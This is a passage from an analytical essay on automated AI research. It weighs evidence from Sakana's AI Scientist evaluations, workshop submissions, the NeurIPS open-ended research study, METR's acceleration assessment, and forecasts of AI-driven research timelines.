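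These averages count all seven papers equally. At most three had no wrong numbers, and dividing the totals among those three gives at least $14 and more than eight hours of human work per paper, or ten hours with installation. The figures could be higher, because those three may have had other serious faults. Someone also has to compare the papers with the code and logs to work out which to trust.

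Beel and colleagues conclude that the AI Scientist works "approximately 3 to 11 times faster than a human researcher". They estimate, without having timed anyone, that a paper of similar quality would take an experienced researcher 10 to 20 hours and an undergraduate 20 to 40. They then divide 10 and 40 by 3.5, the hours of human labour needed when using the AI Scientist. The ratio therefore measures how much labour the system saves, not how quickly it produces a paper. Papoyan mistakenly reported the 3.5 hours as the system's running time. If the estimates are about right, the system does save labour, but only for someone who wants papers of this quality.

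### The verdict and the advice

Beel, Kan and Baumgart's best-known judgement is that the AI Scientist's papers match the work of "an unmotivated undergraduate student rushing to meet a deadline". They think most reputable conferences and journals would reject the papers, but that a student might pass a course with one if the instructor didn't examine the code. They call the system at best an advanced research assistant that needs a lot of supervision, and say tools like it currently "hold little practical value".

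Beel, Kan and Baumgart also call the AI Scientist a significant leap forward. This is compatible with their judgement of the papers' quality because it is based on how much of the process the system completed by itself, how cheaply it did so, and how little of this was possible a few years earlier. Beel (2026) repeated both judgements in January, calling the evaluation "an eye-opener".

The test supports the first judgement better than the second. Beel and colleagues documented the faults in detail, but they did not test any earlier system for comparison, so they could not measure a leap. They also describe the limitations as "technical hurdles rather than fundamental barriers", a forecast that a single run of one system could not test. They suggest that many reviewers and instructors would struggle to tell the papers from human work, which is plausible for a quick skim, but they did not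 ask any reviewers or instructors to try.

Beel, Kan and Baumgart recommended that publishers not accept papers written entirely by AI for now and revisit this position regularly as the technology improves. They thought the automated reviewer could be useful for feedback but should not replace peer review. For universities, they suggested more oral exams and staged assignments. They also proposed a competition in which AI-generated and human papers would go through the same blind review at a major conference such as SIGIR.

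Two of their proposals deal with record-keeping. AI-generated studies would come with research logs containing the prompts, every version of the code and any abandoned runs. A Research Process Markup Language would put these logs into a standard format, and a Research Attribution Markup Language would label each passage as generated, edited or suggested by AI and name the model. The logs look more useful for catching the faults in this test. Readers could use them to see that the e-fold code never changed e from 2, or to check a reported number against the run that produced it. Attribution labels would show readers which passages to check, but they depend on authors filling them in honestly, and a correctly labelled paper can still contain errors.

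## 2025 to 2026: later systems and forecasts of automated science

Beel, Kan and Baumgart expected most of these faults to be temporary. They forecast that later systems would reliably generate ideas, run complex experiments and draft good papers with little supervision. They thought continued progress "could soon" bring AI research up to the level of dedicated Master's or PhD students, and that a contest between AI and human papers might become feasible within a few years. In 2024, Sakana AI had expected its system to improve, probably dramatically. The company went further in *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), predicting papers worthy of the top machine-learning conferences and of "the top journals in science".

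Most of these forecasts are hard to score because they have no dates. "Soon" might still include 2027, and Sakana expected human-level papers "at some point in the future". The contest is the exception, and a small version of it took place almost immediately.

### AI Scientist-v2 and the workshop test

Sakana's second version, AI Scientist-v2, does not use a human-written template. The user names a broad topic and the system writes its own starting code. Lu and colleagues describe four stages: getting a basic version to work, tuning its settings, running the main experiments, and running ablations. In each stage, the system tries several variants of the experiment in parallel. It marks a variant as buggy if the code crashes, or if a model that can read images finds a fault in the plots, such as a missing legend. It then repairs a buggy variant or extends a working one. At the end of the stage,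 a language model picks the variant to use as the starting point for the next. The tuning stage ends only after the code has run on at least two datasets. These changes address some of the complaints from the Siegen test, including the template, the missing figures and the single dataset.

In early 2025 the team submitted three v2 papers to an ICLR workshop called I Can't Believe It's Not Better, with the organisers' consent. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers the workshop reviewed were AI-generated, but not which ones. One of the three v2 papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it in the top 45% of submissions and above the average acceptance threshold. The other two scored below the threshold. The team had decided in advance to withdraw any successful paper, so the organisers never made a final decision on it, though they said they would very probably have accepted it.

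The accepted paper described a failed attempt to improve how neural networks combine familiar elements in new ways. The workshop specialises in negative results, so the failure didn't count against the paper. Sakana AI defends its choice of venue by arguing, rightly, that science needs somewhere to publish negative results, but such a venue also suits a system whose ideas often don't work.

The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions. At that rate, three papers of average quality would have had about a 97% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.3³), with 2.1 acceptances expected. One acceptance in three might suggest that the papers were somewhat below the workshop's average, but three papers are far too few to tell, and the 95% Wilson interval for their acceptance rate runs from 6% to 79%.

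Sakana's staff also chose which papers to send, picking the three they considered best, according to the company's announcement. In Nature, Lu and colleagues add that they filtered the outputs at each stage and chose the final three partly by whether the code ran without errors and correctly implemented the idea. The first version failed on both points in Beel, Kan and Baumgart's evaluation. Lu and colleagues point out that the same papers would have emerged without filtering, alongside others and at a higher total cost. But because people filtered out coding failures by hand, the workshop result reflects the system's best work and is weak evidence of its typical output.

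The team reviewed the three papers itself and judged that none met the standard of ICLR's main conference. In the announcement, it suggested that all three might suit a workshop, but in the Nature paper it puts only one at that level. Among the errors the team found, the system had credited the LSTM, a type of network that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, to "Goodfellow (2016)". The first version had often cited the same textbook in the Siegen evaluation.

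In October 2025, *From AutoRecSys to AutoRecLab* (Beel, Gipp and colleagues, 2025) called the workshop paper a historic milestone and described ARI as "within sight". It urged recommender-systems researchers to build automated laboratories, hold competitions between research agents and open workshop tracks to AI-written papers, provided that authors disclose the AI's role. This position was warmer than February's advice that publishers refuse fully AI-written papers for now. It relied on a generous account of the evidence, which credits v2 with producing the three papers autonomously and omits the human selection. The acknowledgements disclose that ChatGPT wrote the first draft, which the authors edited and checked.

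### The trend in Nature

Nature published the AI Scientist paper in March 2026. The paper's main new evidence about the future comes from having the system write papers with models released between 2023 and 2025, from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5. The automated reviewer tended to give higher scores to papers from newer models, and a line fitted to the scores shows that a model's release date accounts for about half of their variation (R² = 0.517). Papers from the most recent models approached the borderline for acceptance at a workshop.

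Sakana AI called this "a clear scaling law" and remarked that once a capability starts to work in machine learning, it becomes superhuman "surprisingly soon". "A clear scaling law" is too strong, because a scaling law normally relates performance to a measured input such as computing power, and this graph relates it to time. The graph also fits a single line through papers from both the template-based and the template-free versions, so part of the rise may come from changes to the program. Each point averages only three or six papers. In a separate experiment that varied the amount of computation, papers improved when the system could try more variants, up to 30, but the average score stayed at about 4 or below, well short of a weak accept.

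The scores come from Sakana's own reviewer, which tends to be lenient. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) gives another reason for caution about AI judges. In that study, 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas derived from their own papers, and language models' ratings agreed only weakly with theirs. This is indirect evidence about AI reviews of machine-learning papers, because the scientists were rating ideas and worked in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science.

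A comparison from outside Sakana has the same weakness. In *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) ran both versions of the AI Scientist and two other systems on 15 research proposals, then had three language models score the papers from 1 to 5. A newer system called FARS averaged between 2.1 and 2.5, depending on the reviewer, and the other four systems between 1.0 and 1.9. The comparison favored FARS, which had written the proposals, and handicapped the Sakana systems, because a language model merged every three of their papers into one. Two of the reviewers agreed closely (a rank correlation of 0.91), but the third agreed much less with either (0.32). Ravideshik and Kejriwal take the close agreement as validation, though the two models could share a bias.

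Lu and colleagues are more cautious in the Nature paper than the company was in its announcement. They cite an estimate that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete doubles every seven months, and infer that many coding and debugging problems may soon disappear. They are less sure that hallucination, which has proved hard to fix, will also disappear, or that AI can make the kind of conceptual leap behind great science.

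### Expert grading of open-ended research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, August 2026) supports that distinction. The researchers gave an AI agent the research question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables have drifted from its training data. The answers weren't online or in any training data, so the agent couldn't look them up. Those who had written the submissions, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded what the agent wrote.

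The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 of model usage, rented processors and web access. On a scale from 1 to 6, the graders gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1. They called one paper's experimental choices "bizarre" and the other's central inference "a huge leap".

The agents did far better at the engineering. They completed large literature reviews, ran hundreds of experiments and overcame every technical obstacle except a bug in the software that connected them to their tools. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, as the AI Scientist had when editing a 255-line program. This result, which came within 18 months, supports Beel, Kan and Baumgart's description of such problems as "technical hurdles".

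The remaining problems were mostly ones of judgement. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after tests too small to be conclusive. AI reviewers identified many of the problems that the human graders later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than rethinking the research. Their papers had 16 and 36 references, far more than the median of five in the Siegen evaluation but fewer than the 52 and 69 in the human-written papers on the same questions.

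The agents also reported their results more honestly than the AI Scientist had. Kirgis and colleagues searched the logs and code and found no hidden or misrepresented data. When an attractive claim failed a test, the agents dropped it. When a result seemed to overturn one agent's main finding, the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake. The first AI Scientist had not checked its e-fold result in this way.

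Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026) reports similar findings from a much larger experiment. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote studies, reviewed one another's work and shared their code. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Maier writes that the agents checked work reliably when they ran the code but produced few new ideas.

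Two papers are a small sample. The graders in the NeurIPS study also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, though both models are now out of date.

### What counts as automated research

Beel, Kan and Baumgart measured the performance of one system running on one model from May 2024. A forecaster also needs a rate of progress, which requires at least two measurements on comparable tasks. Papoyan's repeat used the same model, so it doesn't provide the second measurement. The NeurIPS study shows which kinds of failure have diminished, but it used a different system on much harder questions, so its results can't be combined with the Siegen results to estimate a rate.

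A forecast also depends on what it counts as success. If a complete manuscript is enough, the AI Scientist succeeded in August 2024, when given a template. If the paper must be accepted at a main conference, the company Intology reported that ACL's main conference accepted one by its system Zochi in 2025. However, people helped to prepare the manuscript, reviewed it internally and took part in the replies to reviewers, which can affect whether a paper is accepted.

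Acceptance is a noisy measure. The paired NeurIPS committees disagreed on about a quarter of their shared submissions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and publicise only the successes. Lu and colleagues avoided that problem by reporting all three of their submissions and stating that they had tried no other venue.

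AI has met a stricter test in mathematics, where it has produced results that experts can build on. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI (2026) announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Earlier in October 2026, the company had released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of approximate solutions. It published both proofs with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz said that the Unique Games proof contains a completely new construction. So not all current AI lacks original ideas.

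The boundary is less clear in the laboratory sciences. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that a system of 950 Claude agents had made its first "discovery" in molecular biology. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) reports the objection that presenting one system as the discoverer is misleading, because new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing set of tools.

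| Standard | When AI met it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A complete manuscript | August 2024 | 290 papers in Sakana's runs and seven in the test by Beel and colleagues, all from human-written templates |
| Workshop acceptance | Early 2025, in effect | One of three v2 papers scored above the threshold, after human selection and without a final decision |
| Main-conference acceptance | 2025, with human help | Zochi's paper at ACL |
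| A result experts can build on | October 2026, in mathematics | OpenAI's proofs, checked in Lean |
| A good answer to an open-ended question in AI research | Not in either case tested by August 2026 | Scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 in the study by Kirgis and colleagues |

### Evidence and forecasts in late 2026

AI can speed up research without doing all of it. The evaluation organisation METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies.

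Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but that sentence omits the finding's qualification about well-defined tasks.

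Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on less tidy work: tasks its own staff do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. On research tasks they reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings, much like the agents in the NeurIPS study. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) had reported an average of 65% for the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. A month later Fable 5.2 scored 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra remained at 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, only Fable improved, and it made a large gain in a single release.

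Forecasters disagree about how far to extrapolate these trends. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. A modest speedup now could grow quickly if it leads to better models that speed up research further.

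The researcher Ege Erdil predicted a longer wait in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who also worked on the NeurIPS study, accept that AI's abilities will keep improving quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they describe a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and argue that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. An essay that accompanied the NeurIPS study, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, supplies a mathematical reason to expect a bottleneck. By Amdahl's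 law, if AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does half of the work in a research project a hundred times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of just under 2, because people still need as long as before for the other half. If AI does 90% of the work at that speed, the factor is about 9. The disagreement is therefore largely about the remaining work, which is choosing questions, recognising dead ends and deciding what would count as an answer. The AI Futures Project's forecast requires AI to take over that part soon as well. OpenAI's proofs are some evidence that it could, since they contained new ideas. However, a proof checker gives a model immediate feedback on whether an idea has worked, and nothing comparable exists for a question about language-model personas.

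Kirgis and colleagues suggest that one way the gap might close is through AI reviewers that reliably recognise good research, which could be used to train better AI researchers. Their AI reviewers consistently rejected the agents' drafts, but both drafts were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well. The same was true in the Siegen evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test on more papers with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, which would give forecasters a second measurement of open-ended research.
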